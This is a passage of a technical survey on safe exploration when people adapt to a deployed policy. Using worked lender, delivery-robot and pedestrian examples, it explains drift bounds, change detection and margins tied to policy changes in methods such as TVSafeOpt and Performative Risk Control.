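Suppose the lender stays at 0.9 until defaults settle at 9.2, then retreats to 0.6. That share would have produced 5 defaults before applicants learned to tailor their forms, and it produces 6.8 in the long run. But right after the retreat x is still 0.45, so defaults are 2 + 3 + 2.7 = 7.7. They fall only as fast as applicants stop tailoring, and it takes about 75 rounds for 0.6 to become safe again. Even 0.5, the first share the lender tested, would produce 7.2 defaults right after the retreat. To meet the limit at once, the lender must cut the share to 0.46.

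Many safe exploration methods depend on such a retreat. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) reports that work promising zero violations generally assumes a fallback policy that stays within the limit by a known margin, called slack. SOOPER, for instance, hands control to a cautious policy whenever the cost budget is at risk. For the lender, the slack at 0.6 is 2 defaults before any reaction, 0.2 in the long run, and −0.7 just after the retreat. The slack therefore depends on what the lender did before as well as on the fallback, and testing high shares uses it up.

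The lender could protect itself by choosing a fallback that is safe after any history. Since x can never exceed 0.5, every share up to 0.4 always meets the limit. The lender would have a wider range of safe fallbacks if it never went above 0.625, because x could then not exceed 0.3125 and every share up to 0.625 would remain safe. In this example, the lender loses fallbacks only by going above the long-run limit, and its early readings give it reason to do that.

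A stronger reaction could leave the lender with no fallback. If tailoring counted for 12x instead of 6x, the default rate after the same period at 0.9 would be above 7 at every share, however small. The lender would have to suspend automatic approval until applicants had lost some of what they learned.

The example also assumes that applicants forget as fast as they learn. Brown and colleagues prove that if a population's next state depends weakly enough on its previous one, the population eventually settles into the same behaviour under a given policy, wherever it started. But applicants may not forget a trick that brokers have written down. If x could rise but never fall, 0.6 would stay at 7.7 defaults permanently.

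### A reaction to the learning rule

So far applicants have responded to shares the lender has used. They may also respond to what they expect the lender to do next.

Suppose a single broker prepares most of the applications and can tailor them whenever it likes, up to x = 0.5a. The lender announces a trial at a = 0.8 and promises to raise the share further if defaults stay below 7. The broker tailors nothing during the trial, giving up some business now to get more later, so the lender measures 6 defaults. If the lender then declares 0.8 final, the broker has no reason to hold back, and defaults rise to 8.4 at the same share.

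Running the trial longer does not help, because the reading stays at 6 until the trial ends. The lender also cannot work out x from its own past actions, since two lenders with identical histories can have different default rates at the same share if applicants expect one to keep learning and the other to stop. This kind of reaction breaks the assumption that harm depends only on the learner's current and past actions. Harm also depends on the rule by which the learner will choose its future actions, so a measurement made under one rule may not apply under another.

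Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) reach the same conclusion for online platforms in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. In their model, a platform commits to a way of learning, and a user who knows how it learns considers the long run when choosing how to behave. For example, a Facebook user might skip an interesting post to avoid a flood of similar ones. The data the platform gathers under one algorithm therefore do not reflect how the user would behave under another.

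Learning slowly may reduce the problem. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, show that if people value later rewards less than present ones, they gain nothing by misleading the system by much when it waits long enough before using their responses. They then act almost as they would if only the present reward mattered, and a robust learner can handle the small difference. Cen and colleagues doubt that delay would work in practice, because they think users consider how a platform will use their data without much regard for when. The disagreement is about how patient people are, which is an empirical question.

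Borrowers respond to expectations. In a South African experiment reported in *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009), a lender waited until the loan paperwork was complete, then told some borrowers that they would keep their low interest rate on future loans if they repaid this one. The promise did not change their current loan, but those borrowers defaulted 13 to 21% less than the average, depending on the measure.

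Expectations can also increase harm. Mayer, Morrison and colleagues (2014), in *Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior*, studied a legal settlement in which the American mortgage lender Countrywide agreed to offer easier terms to borrowers seriously behind on their payments. Immediately after the announcement, Countrywide's monthly delinquency rate rose by more than half a percentage point, or about 10% in relative terms. The estimated rise in defaults was largest among borrowers who would otherwise have been least likely to default, whom a lender relying on past records would have considered safest.

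## Is it enough to treat the reaction as change over time?

A lender that cannot observe how applicants adapt could still account for drift in the default rate at every share, whatever the cause. Several safe exploration methods do this by replacing the fixed constraint function g(x) with g(x, t), which also depends on time, and assuming a limit on how fast it can change.

### Letting old measurements expire

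Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, developed TVSafeOpt, a version of SafeOpt for constraints that change. Both algorithms rely on a kernel, a formula for how closely the statistical model expects two measurements to agree. SafeOpt's kernel depends only on how similar the two actions are. TVSafeOpt multiplies it by a second factor that falls as the time between the measurements grows. In one of the tests, this factor for the safety constraint was

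exp(−(t − t′)² / (2 · 15²)),

where t and t′ are the times of the two measurements. It equals 0.61 for measurements 15 steps apart, 0.14 for 30 steps and 0.01 for 45. A measurement from 45 steps ago therefore tells the model almost nothing about the present, and the interval for an action that nobody has tried recently becomes wide again.

TVSafeOpt also needs a drift bound, b(t), which caps how far the harm of any action can change between one step and the next. With the signs reversed as for SafeOpt, an action x′ belongs to the new safe set only if some action x in the previous safe set satisfies

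u(x) + L · d(x, x′) + b(t) ≤ h.

TVSafeOpt widens the old interval by the drift bound at both ends before intersecting it with the new one, whereas SafeOpt's intervals can only narrow. TVSafeOpt's safe set can therefore shrink, and can lose even the initial safe action. If no action passes the test, the algorithm stops.

Li and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action in the safe set meets the constraint at every step. The proof assumes what SafeOpt assumes (a safe start, a known slope L and a known bound on the function's complexity) and adds a drift bound that is correct for every future step. The constraint function can move in any way within that bound. However, the theorem covers only actions in the safe set, so it is of no use once the set is empty. The guarantee of finding a nearly optimal action applies only to periods when the function stops changing.

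In a synthetic test, the safe region was a disc that moved back and forth, so the starting action was sometimes unsafe. TVSafeOpt excluded it at those times, while SafeOpt kept treating it as safe. Li and colleagues then simulated a station of three gas compressors with changing demand and wear. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer violations than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region. TVSafeOpt's cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the best achievable results, was 74.9% higher than SafeOpt's. Li and colleagues concede that the slope and the drift bound are hard to estimate in practice. They offer a version that needs neither, but the theorem does not cover it.

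Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems*, applied a similar idea to a setting that is closer than compressor wear to a reaction by other decision-makers. Several machines tune their controllers at once, and each machine's choice affects the result for all. Each machine has access only to its neighbours' choices, so it treats the effect of the others as change over time. In a trial with three machines, the result changed most abruptly around the middle of the process, when all three were exploring. Earlier, each had few certified options, and towards the end each was settling on one. Tokmak and colleagues therefore built a kernel that allows for rougher changes midway. In their simulations, including one of a line of trucks, no trial broke the safety limit.

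This setting is the most favorable one for treating a reaction as drift. The machines all ran the same cautious algorithm for a known number of rounds, so the designers could predict when the machines would change most. Pedestrians and loan applicants don't change on a known schedule.

### Reinforcement learning with adaptive constraints

Work on sequences of decisions has also moved from fixed constraints to changing ones. In *BECON* (2026), the permitted cost varies over time while the environment's dynamics stay the same. More often, the limit stays fixed and the conditions change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared eight algorithms on three simulated robot tasks. In two of them, a running robot lost a leg and later regained it. In the third, a robot arm moved from one household task to the next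 and had to avoid tipping over a mug.

None of the eight algorithms solved the problem, and violations rose when the task changed. One variant, which subtracted a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward, had a 95% lower total cost of violations than a standard algorithm on the two-legged runner, but earned 22% less reward. On the arm, its final score fell from 0.89 to 0.14. The tests were also easier in some respects than they could have been, because the algorithms were given the timing of each task change and the constraints limited only expected cost.

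*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presented LILAC+, a system that adjusts constraints before conditions change. It estimates the current context, forecasts the next few, and uses both to set limits such as the minimum gap to the car in front. It tightens the limits if the forecast change is faster than the largest recent change it recovered from. It also spreads a total safety budget over the remaining steps, with a smaller allowance per step when the predicted risk is high.

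The test was a simulated motorway merge in which Tomashevskiy varied the traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the sensor noise. The results are averages over 30 runs from 10 random seeds:

| Method | Time steps with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive constraints (LILAC+) | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints already removed 97% of the violations. Adapting them removed two-thirds of the rest but lost another 8% of the reward. The LILAC+ detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, an advantage it would not have on a real road. The method's safety argument depends on accurate forecasts, a limit on how fast conditions change, and at least one safe action at every moment.

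The experimenter imposed every change in this test, so the car's merging did not make the other drivers more aggressive. The system made its forecasts by counting how often one context had followed another, and did not use the car's own behaviour as an input. A later system, in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints*, also assumes that the next context can be predicted from earlier ones. If other drivers learn from a cautious car that they can cut in, forecasts of this kind will miss the change until it appears in the recorded contexts.

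### When the AI causes the drift

In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) call drift passive if outside factors cause it and active if the system's own past actions do. The drift that an ageing population causes in a hospital's data is passive because, as Fybish and Susnjak point out, it happens whatever the hospital predicts.

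An algorithm that mistakes active drift for passive drift can make the drift worse. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, a robot gets a daily reward of 8 if it walks to do its task and 10 if it runs, but running wears out its motors and lowers all later rewards. Suppose each day of running lowers them by 5%. After five days of running, the reward for running is 7.7, less than the 8 the robot would have got by always walking. But the reward for walking is now only 6.2, so an algorithm that attributes the decline to outside factors keeps making the robot run, which wears out the motors further.

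Advice for handling passive drift can also strengthen a reaction. According to *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025), an agent in a changing environment must "explore more aggressively than in the stationary setting" to keep up. If exploration causes the changes, more exploration causes more drift, which seems to call for still more exploration.

Theories of drifting constraints often exclude this loop by assumption. *Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) lets the constraint change arbitrarily from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the first round, so the changes cannot depend on what the learner does. Even then, the guarantee limits only cumulative violation. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) assumes a fixed cap on how much the constraint changes per round, as for a solar-powered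 sensor whose energy budget follows the sun. The learner in that paper can check the cap because it sees the whole constraint function after every round, whereas in safe exploration the learner sees only the harm of the action it took.

An invented example shows how a reaction can break a drift bound. A town allows a company up to 100 delivery robots on its pavements, provided that they cause no more than 10 near misses with pedestrians per 1,000 trips. With n robots in use, the rate is

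near misses = 2 + 0.04n + 0.06m,

where m is the number of robots that pedestrians are used to. People who see robots every day stop watching out for them, and each week m moves a tenth of the way towards n. In the long run m equals n and the rate is 2 + 0.1n, so up to 80 robots are safe permanently.

The company begins with 10 robots. The rate rises by 0.06 in the first week, then more slowly, and settles at 3. The company therefore sets its drift bound at 0.06 a week. If its measurements are exact and it uses the correct slope of 0.04, it can certify all 100 robots, because 3 + 0.04 × 90 + 0.06 = 6.66.

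With 100 robots in use, the rate starts at 6.6 and rises by 0.54 in the first week, nine times the drift bound of 0.06. After nine weeks it is 9.91, and under the bound another week still counts as safe. After ten weeks it is 10.12. An attentive company would have noticed the problem early, because the first week's rise already exceeded the bound. But the guarantee stopped holding as soon as the company deployed the larger fleet, and the company could not have worked out the right bound from the pilot without knowing how drift would grow with the number of robots.

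### A bound that covers the reaction, and its price

The company can repair the guarantee by choosing a bound that covers the fastest possible reaction. Since m and n are never more than 100 apart, the rate for a given fleet cannot rise by more than 0.06 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.6 in a week. The theorem for TVSafeOpt then applies again, because its proof uses only the speed of the drift, not its cause. The company would still certify 100 robots, but it would withdraw the certification after seven weeks, when the rate reached 9.42. It could still use its old measurement from the pilot to certify a fleet of 50, because 3 + 9 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 40 = 10.

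The drawback is that measurements expire quickly, even when little is changing. Twelve weeks after the pilot, its last measurement would no longer be enough to certify even the original 10 robots, since 3 + 12 × 0.6 = 10.2, though 10 robots could never cause more than 8.4 near misses per 1,000 trips, however careless people had become. New measurements help, but they take time and require deploying the fleet in question.

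TVSafeOpt is much more restrictive if people react quickly. Suppose pedestrians get used to a new fleet within a week. The bound must then be 0.06 × 100 = 6, and the largest fleet the company can certify from its pilot is 35. With 35 robots in use, the rate is only 5.5, but adding the bound of 6 takes it over the limit. The safe set is then empty and TVSafeOpt stops, although 80 robots would have been safe permanently.

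A company that limits its own steps needs a smaller bound. If people react within the period, a sufficient bound is

b = L_z · ε · s,

where s is the largest permitted change in policy, ε is the population's sensitivity and L_z caps how much the harm changes per unit of change in behaviour. In the robot example, L_z is 0.06 and ε is 1. If the company never changes its fleet by more than 5 robots a week, the bound falls from 6 to 0.3. It can then build up to 77 robots and keep them in use, but getting there takes 14 weeks.

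All of this requires limits on how strongly and quickly people can react, and the company needs those limits before it has seen how people react to a large fleet. The step limit also doesn't help when people respond to expectations, as the broker did when it changed its behaviour after the lender declared a trial over. The approval share had not moved, so a bound tied to its movement would have allowed for no drift.

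### Why detecting the change comes too late

Some methods wait for evidence of a change instead of assuming a drift bound. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2024) combines SafeOpt with a detector that compares each new measurement with the model's prediction. If the two differ too much, the algorithm discards nearly all its data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again.

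The method worked well on small drones. In one simulation, the researchers altered a drone's control system partway through. The drone crashed in all 50 runs with a version of SafeOpt that kept exploring, and in none with the event-triggered method. In a similar experiment with real drones, SafeOpt led to crashes in two of ten runs, whether it kept exploring or explored only for a limited phase. The event-triggered method again had no crashes.

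However, the detector can be too late for an every-round guarantee. It needs a measurement taken after the change, and the system gets that measurement by deploying a policy it certified before the change. If pedestrians adapted at once to a jump from 10 to 100 robots, the rate in the first week would be 12, and the detector would report a violation that had already happened. In their proof, Holzapfel and colleagues handle this by assuming that the detector catches every relevant change and that the controller in use at that moment survives it. Surviving means avoiding a crash, which can be a weaker condition than staying within the safety limit.

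They also assume that conditions stay fixed for a minimum time between changes. If people adapt a little after every deployment, conditions may never stay fixed that long, and each small shift can stay below the detector's threshold. That threshold is highest during exploration, because the algorithm is testing the actions with the most uncertain outcomes. Exploring again after a reset can provoke the same reaction.

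An alarm also doesn't show whether the company's own robots caused the change. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish drift caused by a model from other drift. Their alternative, which resembles a controlled experiment, divides cases into groups, gives each group a fixed prediction regardless of the facts, and swaps the predictions after a set time. If the number of similar cases rises or falls in step with the predictions, the model is probably influencing its own data.

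In the simulations, longer periods between swaps made the effect easier to detect, and the test missed weak effects when the periods were short. Giving more of the cases to the ordinary model made detection harder. The test therefore works best when many people receive arbitrary predictions for a long time. A lender using it would have to approve some applicants it expects to default, which its limit on defaults may not allow.

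## Can a guarantee be carried from one deployment to the next?

A drift bound makes every measurement lose value as time passes, even in weeks when the robot company leaves its fleet alone. This is wasteful if people are reacting to the policy, because once they have adjusted, an unchanged policy should keep producing the same results. Several methods published since 2025 therefore tie the safety margin to changes in the policy instead of the passing of time. They measure harm under the present policy, among people who have already reacted to it, and choose a next policy for which

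harm recalculated for the next policy + sampling error + sensitivity × size of the policy change ≤ limit.

The recalculation covers changes in what the system does to the same people, and the last term covers how people will change their behavior in response. This last term has the same form as the bound for a company that limits its own steps, but it applies only once per change. After the next deployment, the system measures the new policy's harm directly and no longer needs the margin.

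### Lowering a threshold step by step

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a procedure for systems with a single adjustable threshold, λ. Suppose the lender's model predicts each applicant's probability of falling seriously behind on payments. The lender automatically approves applicants whose predicted probability is at most 1 − λ and passes the others to its staff. It automatically approves almost nobody at λ = 1, and more people as it lowers λ.

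The procedure needs a measure of harm that cannot rise, for any applicant, when the threshold rises. The lender has so far limited the default rate among approved loans, but that rate could rise if a stricter threshold excluded more good borrowers than bad ones. Li and colleagues instead measure bad approvals as a share of all applicants. A bad approval is an automatic approval of someone who later falls behind. Raising the threshold never adds a bad approval, so this share cannot rise.

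Suppose the lender permits 5 bad approvals per 100 applicants and has measured 2 at λ = 0.60. From the same applicants' records, it calculates that each reduction of 0.10 in the threshold would add 1 more if nobody changed their behaviour. It allows 0.5 for sampling error and assumes that people's reaction to each reduction of 0.10 adds at most 1.5. A threshold of 0.50 then just meets the limit:

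2 + 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 5.

If the lender had not allowed for the reaction, it would have set the threshold at 0.35, because 2 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 5. If the reaction is as strong as the lender assumed, bad approvals at that threshold would settle at 8.25 per 100.

The reaction may also be weaker than the lender assumed. If it adds only 0.5 bad approvals for each 0.10 reduction in the threshold, the lender measures 3.5 bad approvals at λ = 0.50. After the allowance for sampling error, it has 1 to spare, so it lowers the threshold to 0.46, and later steps bring the threshold close to 0.43. Assuming too high a sensitivity slows the lender down, but after each new measurement it can use the part of the margin that proved unnecessary.

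In symbols, the next threshold is the lowest λ for which

R̂(λ_old, λ) + c + τ · (λ_old − λ) ≤ α.

Here R̂(λ_old, λ) is the average loss that λ would have caused among the people who applied under λ_old. The allowance for sampling error is c, the assumed sensitivity is τ, and the limit is α. The procedure starts at a threshold known to cause no loss and stops when a step is smaller than a preset minimum, which limits the number of rounds. The procedure divides its permitted failure probability, δ, among all the rounds it might need, so allowing more rounds gives each a smaller share and makes c larger.

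Li and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, three promises hold together:

1. Each new threshold meets the limit for the people who reacted to the previous one, so it is safe at the moment of the change.
2. Each threshold meets the limit for the people who react to it, so it is also safe once they have adjusted.
3. The final threshold is not much too cautious: its risk is at least α − Δα, where the user chooses the tolerance Δα in advance.

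The second promise holds if τ is at least γ, the population's true sensitivity. When people react to the new threshold, the loss rises by at most γ times the step, and the procedure has left room for an increase of τ times the step.

The first two promises together also cover a gradual reaction. In Brown and colleagues' model of slow adjustment, the population after a change is a mixture of old and new behaviour, and its average loss lies between the averages for the two. Both averages are within the limit, so the loss stays within it throughout the transition, as long as people had settled under the old threshold before the lender changed it.

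The theorem requires the user to choose a τ no smaller than γ and to know a threshold that causes no loss. The lender can easily meet the second condition with a threshold that approves nobody automatically. The loss must also change continuously with the threshold and never rise as the threshold rises. If there is too little data for the tolerance the user wants, the procedure returns the initial safe threshold and the lender gains nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting a single threshold may sometimes bring no improvement where retraining the whole model might.

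The procedure can only lower the threshold or stop. If a recession raised defaults halfway through, the procedure would stop and leave the current threshold in place, even if that threshold had become unsafe. It therefore handles reactions to the lender's policy, but not the outside changes for which TVSafeOpt uses a drift bound.

### The credit simulation

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a public data set of about 150,000 borrowers, roughly 10,000 of whom had fallen seriously behind. Because bad borrowers were rare, the researchers used a subset with similar numbers of good and bad ones. They set the limit at 30 bad approvals per 100 applicants, used 2,000 samples in each round, and allowed a 10% probability of failure.

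Li and colleagues also programmed applicants to react to the threshold. Every applicant who could get automatic approval by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 did so, without changing their actual chance of repaying. A slightly lower threshold therefore brings a few more people within reach of approval, and the sensitivity depends on how many of them are bad borrowers. The researchers multiplied the share of bad borrowers (0.432) by the greatest density of their predicted risks (3.20) to get a sensitivity of at most 1.38.

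The final threshold almost always had a risk between α − Δα and α with τ = 2, which is above this bound, and with τ = 1, which is below it. The final risk also stayed within the limit at τ = 0.8 and 0.5. The failure rate exceeded the permitted 10% only once τ fell to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2.

Li and colleagues give several reasons for this slack. The figure of 1.38 is calculated as if bad borrowers were as dense around every threshold as they are at the densest point, and the sensitivity that mattered in these runs may have been between 0.2 and 0.5. The procedure also allows for the largest possible sampling variance and protects every round it might need. By its formulas, about 0.07 of the 0.082 tolerance at τ = 1 was for sampling error, not the reaction. The safe runs with a small τ are therefore weak support for guessing the sensitivity. They succeeded because the worst case did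 not occur in a simulation where the researchers had written the reaction themselves.

The simulation also gave the lender information it would lack in practice. Calculating the loss at a lower threshold requires knowing which of the applicants not yet approved would fall behind. The data set contains the outcome for every applicant, but a real lender would know it only for the loans its staff approved.

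A second experiment dealt with rare but costly outcomes. Li and colleagues kept the natural mix of borrowers, only 6.4% of whom fell behind on payments, and assigned each delinquency a random loss between 0 and 1. Because so few borrowers fell behind, the average loss was small under almost any policy, so they limited the average of the worst 10% of losses, a measure known as conditional value at risk.

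Limiting the average loss in the worst tenth of cases requires a much larger margin than limiting the overall average. If a reaction raises losses only in that tenth, the tenth's average rises ten times as much as the overall average. The sensitivity of the overall average was at most 0.205 in this population, so τ had to be at least 2.05. The researchers also raised the sample size to 10,000 per round, because most applicants cause no loss and provide little information about the worst cases. They set a limit of 0.25 and a tolerance of 0.12, and every run ended between 0.13 and 0.25.

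### A car and a pedestrian

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* uses the same kind of margin for a car that drives near a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps a minimum distance from it, plus a safety radius, r, for prediction errors. The error for each recorded pedestrian is their largest deviation from the predicted path. If pedestrians don't react to the car, conformal prediction can use these errors to choose a radius that covers 90% of pedestrians.

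If pedestrians do react, the car's plan and the radius depend on each other. A smaller radius lets the car drive closer to pedestrians, which can make them move differently, so the recorded errors no longer show how large the radius should be. New recordings under the new plan would give another radius, which would change the plan again.

The researchers handle this with adversarially robust conformal prediction, a technique for data that an opponent may have altered by a limited amount. It enlarges the conformal radius by the largest increase in error that such an alteration could cause. In the car's case, the change of plan takes the place of the opponent's alteration.

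The size of the addition depends on two constants. L_U caps how much the car's plan changes for each unit of change in the radius, and β_T caps how much the pedestrian's path changes for each unit of change in the plan. Their product, κ = β_T · L_U, is the gain of the whole loop: the most that a pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the radius. If q is the radius that the latest recordings support, the next radius must satisfy

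r_new ≥ q + κ · |r_new − r_old|.

Suppose the car has used a radius of 2 metres, the recordings support 1 metre, and κ is 0.25. Reducing the radius all the way to 1 metre would be premature, because the change of plan could increase the pedestrian's deviation by up to 0.25 metres. The smallest radius that satisfies the condition is

r_new = (q + κ · r_old) / (1 + κ) = (1 + 0.5) / 1.25 = 1.2 metres.

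The radius shrinks by 0.8 metres, so the margin is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 metres, which is the difference between 1 and 1.2. The car then drives with this radius, and new recordings replace the old ones.

When the recordings call for a larger radius, the formula becomes (q − κ · r_old) / (1 − κ). For example, if the car has used 1 metre and the recordings support 1.3, the next radius at κ = 0.25 is 1.4 metres. The extra 0.1 metres is necessary because increasing the radius changes the plan, and pedestrians may react to that change too.

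The method requires κ to be below 1 because, if κ is 1 or more, each metre added to the radius may require at least another metre of margin, so no increase is ever enough. A radius that is too large can still shrink, but only slowly. With κ = 10, the recordings in the first example would justify reducing it only from 2 metres to 1.91.

The guarantee holds for each update separately. With probability at least 1 − δ, the recordings are good enough that the next plan keeps its distance from the pedestrian with probability at least 1 − α. The method achieves the 1 − δ confidence by choosing a more cautious radius. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 recordings, it takes the 939th smallest error instead of the 900th. Unlike Performative Risk Control, it does not divide δ among the rounds. Over 20 updates, the permitted failure probabilities of 5% add up to 100%, so a guarantee covering all 20 would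 require a smaller δ.

### When the radius settles

A radius r* is self-consistent if it produces a plan under which the recordings support exactly r*. Such a radius is the counterpart of a performatively stable policy. By the convergence theorem, the radius approaches r*, apart from sampling error, if κ is below 1/3.

The stricter condition comes from two errors that can add up. Suppose the present radius is a distance e from r*. The recordings may be off by as much as κe, because pedestrians are reacting to a plan made for the wrong radius. The margin for the change of plan can contribute another κe. If the radius has to grow, the update formula divides the total by 1 − κ, so the next distance from r* can be as large as

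2κ / (1 − κ) · e.

This factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. At κ = 0.25 it is 2/3, so the distance shrinks by at least a third in each round. At κ = 0.6 it is 3, and the bound no longer shows that the radius approaches r*.

The radius converges under a weaker condition when it has to shrink, because the formula then divides by 1 + κ and the resulting factor, 2κ / (1 + κ), is below 1 for every κ below 1. If the car starts with too large a radius and has exact measurements, it approaches r* from above even when κ is between 1/3 and 1. The stricter condition, κ below 1/3, matters if sampling error makes the radius too small and it has to grow again. Safety in each episode does not depend on convergence, since a system can meet the safety condition in every round while its radius keeps changing.

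### Did the margin make a difference?

The first simulation involved a car and a pedestrian, with 1,000 recorded runs per episode. The pedestrian walked in a straight line but veered away from the car, more strongly the closer it came. The car's predictor was designed to ignore this effect. The simulation compared five rules for setting the radius. Two used the full method, either searching for the smallest radius that satisfies the safety condition or calculating it from κ. A naive rule used new measurements in every episode but added no margin. A one-time rule kept the margin but used only the first measurement. The split rule used a fixed radius based on data from pedestrians who had not reacted to any car.

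| Rule | New measurements each episode | Margin for the reaction | Pedestrian's path inside the predicted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, by search | Yes | Yes | Met the 90% target |
| Full method, by formula | Yes | Yes | Met the 90% target |
| Naive | Yes | No | Near zero at first, then recovered |
| One-time | No | Yes | Fell to near zero |
| Split | No | No | Fell to near zero |

Both versions of the full method settled at a radius of about 0.78. The naive rule's predictions failed during the early episodes, when its radius was changing most, and recovered once the radius settled. The one-time rule's failure shows that a margin alone is not enough. The margin is proportional to the change in the radius, so it disappears when the radius stops changing. The rule then relies on a measurement of people who were reacting to a different plan.

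However, a pedestrian can leave the predicted region without being hit. In this simulation, the unpredicted push was always directly away from the car, so much of the prediction error was harmless. The one-time and split rules even gave the car a lower driving cost, because their radius of about 0.54 let it take a more direct route. Their collapse in coverage means that they had lost their guarantee, but it does not measure how many collisions they would cause. Only the full method kept both the predictions and the actual distance on target while reducing the driving cost from its cautious start.

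In the second test, one quadcopter flew to a goal among five others in a simulator. The researchers set κ to 0.6, took 200 recordings per episode and started with a radius of 8 metres. The first recordings supported a radius of 1.31 metres, so the formula gave (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres for the next flight. By the fifth update the radius was 1.02 metres, and the reward for progress towards the goal had risen from about 1.6 to 2.68. More than 90% of the other quadcopters' paths stayed inside the predicted regions.

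Every rule in this test, including the one without a margin, avoided all collisions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the margin prevents accidents. The researchers explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions among similar machines and hardly changed their behaviour when the first one changed its plan. The full method earned more reward than the naive rule because it ended with a smaller radius, but the margin does not obviously explain that advantage. If κ is really below 1, only one radius is self-consistent, and both rules should settle near it, apart from sampling error.

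Later work gives stronger evidence that leaving out the margin can cause harm. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to feedback controllers, which choose each action from the current state instead of following a fixed plan. In the paper's constructed example, a controller must keep a quantity above zero, but its model gets the direction of the controller's effect wrong. An old policy happens to be safe in every run. Engineers measure the model's error under that policy, choose a margin large enough to cover the error in 90% of the runs, and build it into a new controller.

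The margin makes the new controller push harder in the direction that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. In every run, the quantity falls below zero and the model's error exceeds the margin. The error changes because the controller's own actions change, not because anyone reacts to them. But the engineers make the same statistical mistake as in the car example, using a measurement made under one policy to certify another.

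Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar effect in simulated teams of robots. Ground robots and aircraft had to hold a formation while avoiding obstacles, and each robot's margin affected the others' movements. When the researchers removed the allowance for changes in the margins, coverage fell below the 90% target and more robots collided with obstacles. In another variant, each robot adjusted its margin but ignored changes in the others' margins, and the aircraft's coverage fell below the target after the fifth update. For a team, the relevant policy change therefore includes every member's change.

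A developer could also accept some unsafe early deployments and ask for a guarantee only at the end. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly measures prediction errors and deploys a new planner without adding a margin. As with repeated retraining, the process settles if the reaction to each new planner is weak enough, and the safety guarantee applies to the settled behaviour. In simulations with two and three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% better than with other conformal methods. A guarantee only at the end may be enough if the early rounds take place in a simulator, but on a public road it would not cover pedestrians in those rounds.

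### How much depends on the sensitivity bound

Sensitivity means different things in the two methods. The car's method needs a cap on the pedestrian's reaction in nearly every encounter. If the car followed two similar plans, the same pedestrian with the same intentions would have to take similar paths. This is often false at a crossing, where a slightly faster car may make someone wait who would otherwise have walked, changing their path by several metres. With jumps like this, κ is too large to be useful.

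Performative Risk Control requires only that the distribution of losses shift gradually. Individuals may change abruptly, as long as few do so at once. This happened in the credit simulation, where an applicant just within reach of approval lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 while another just out of reach changed nothing. The sensitivity was still no more than 1.38, because a small step in the threshold affected only the people near it. If brokers started tailoring everybody's applications at the same threshold, even this weaker condition would fail.

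For the car, the bound also becomes looser as the encounter gets longer. β_T is calculated by following a small difference in the car's actions forward in time, assuming the worst possible effect at every step. If a difference between two paths can grow by 10% per step, it can become 117 times as large after 50 steps. Real pedestrians may correct their course and never diverge that far, but the bound must also cover the case where they don't. As a result, κ can easily exceed 1 even when the actual reaction is mild.

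Cherenson and Panagou show that such a calculation can work well when engineers know the system's equations. For six aircraft carrying a shared load, they derived sensitivities of 0.106 for the light aircraft and 0.324 for the heavy ones. They simulated pairs of missions that differed only in the margins, and every observed sensitivity was below the calculated bound. In the formation task they used values of 9.4 and 10.3, so the margins could shrink only in small steps. Lenders and car makers have no comparable equations for people.

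They could instead estimate the sensitivity from data. If the estimate is a valid upper bound with probability 1 − δ_β, the confidence in the next policy falls from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − δ_β. But the estimate that the car researchers suggest compares behaviour under radii from the whole permitted range, including some that may be too small to be safe. The method was supposed to rule those out before anybody tried them.

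### Waiting for people to settle

A correct sensitivity bound is still not enough if the system collects its data too early. Suppose the lender has lowered its threshold from 0.60 to 0.50, and people react as strongly as it assumed. Bad approvals will eventually rise to 4.5 per 100. If the lender measures them when people have made only a tenth of their adjustment, it finds 3.15 per 100 and concludes that it can lower the threshold again, to about 0.45. Once people have fully adjusted to that threshold, bad approvals reach 5.85 per 100, above the limit of 5.

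The procedure counted the reaction to the second step but missed most of the reaction to the first. A larger τ would reduce the error by making the second step smaller. But if the lender keeps lowering the threshold before people finish adjusting, their unfinished reactions can accumulate, while the margin covers only the latest step. The lender needs to either wait for people to settle, as in Brown and colleagues' slower form of retraining, or add an allowance for all the adjustment still to come.

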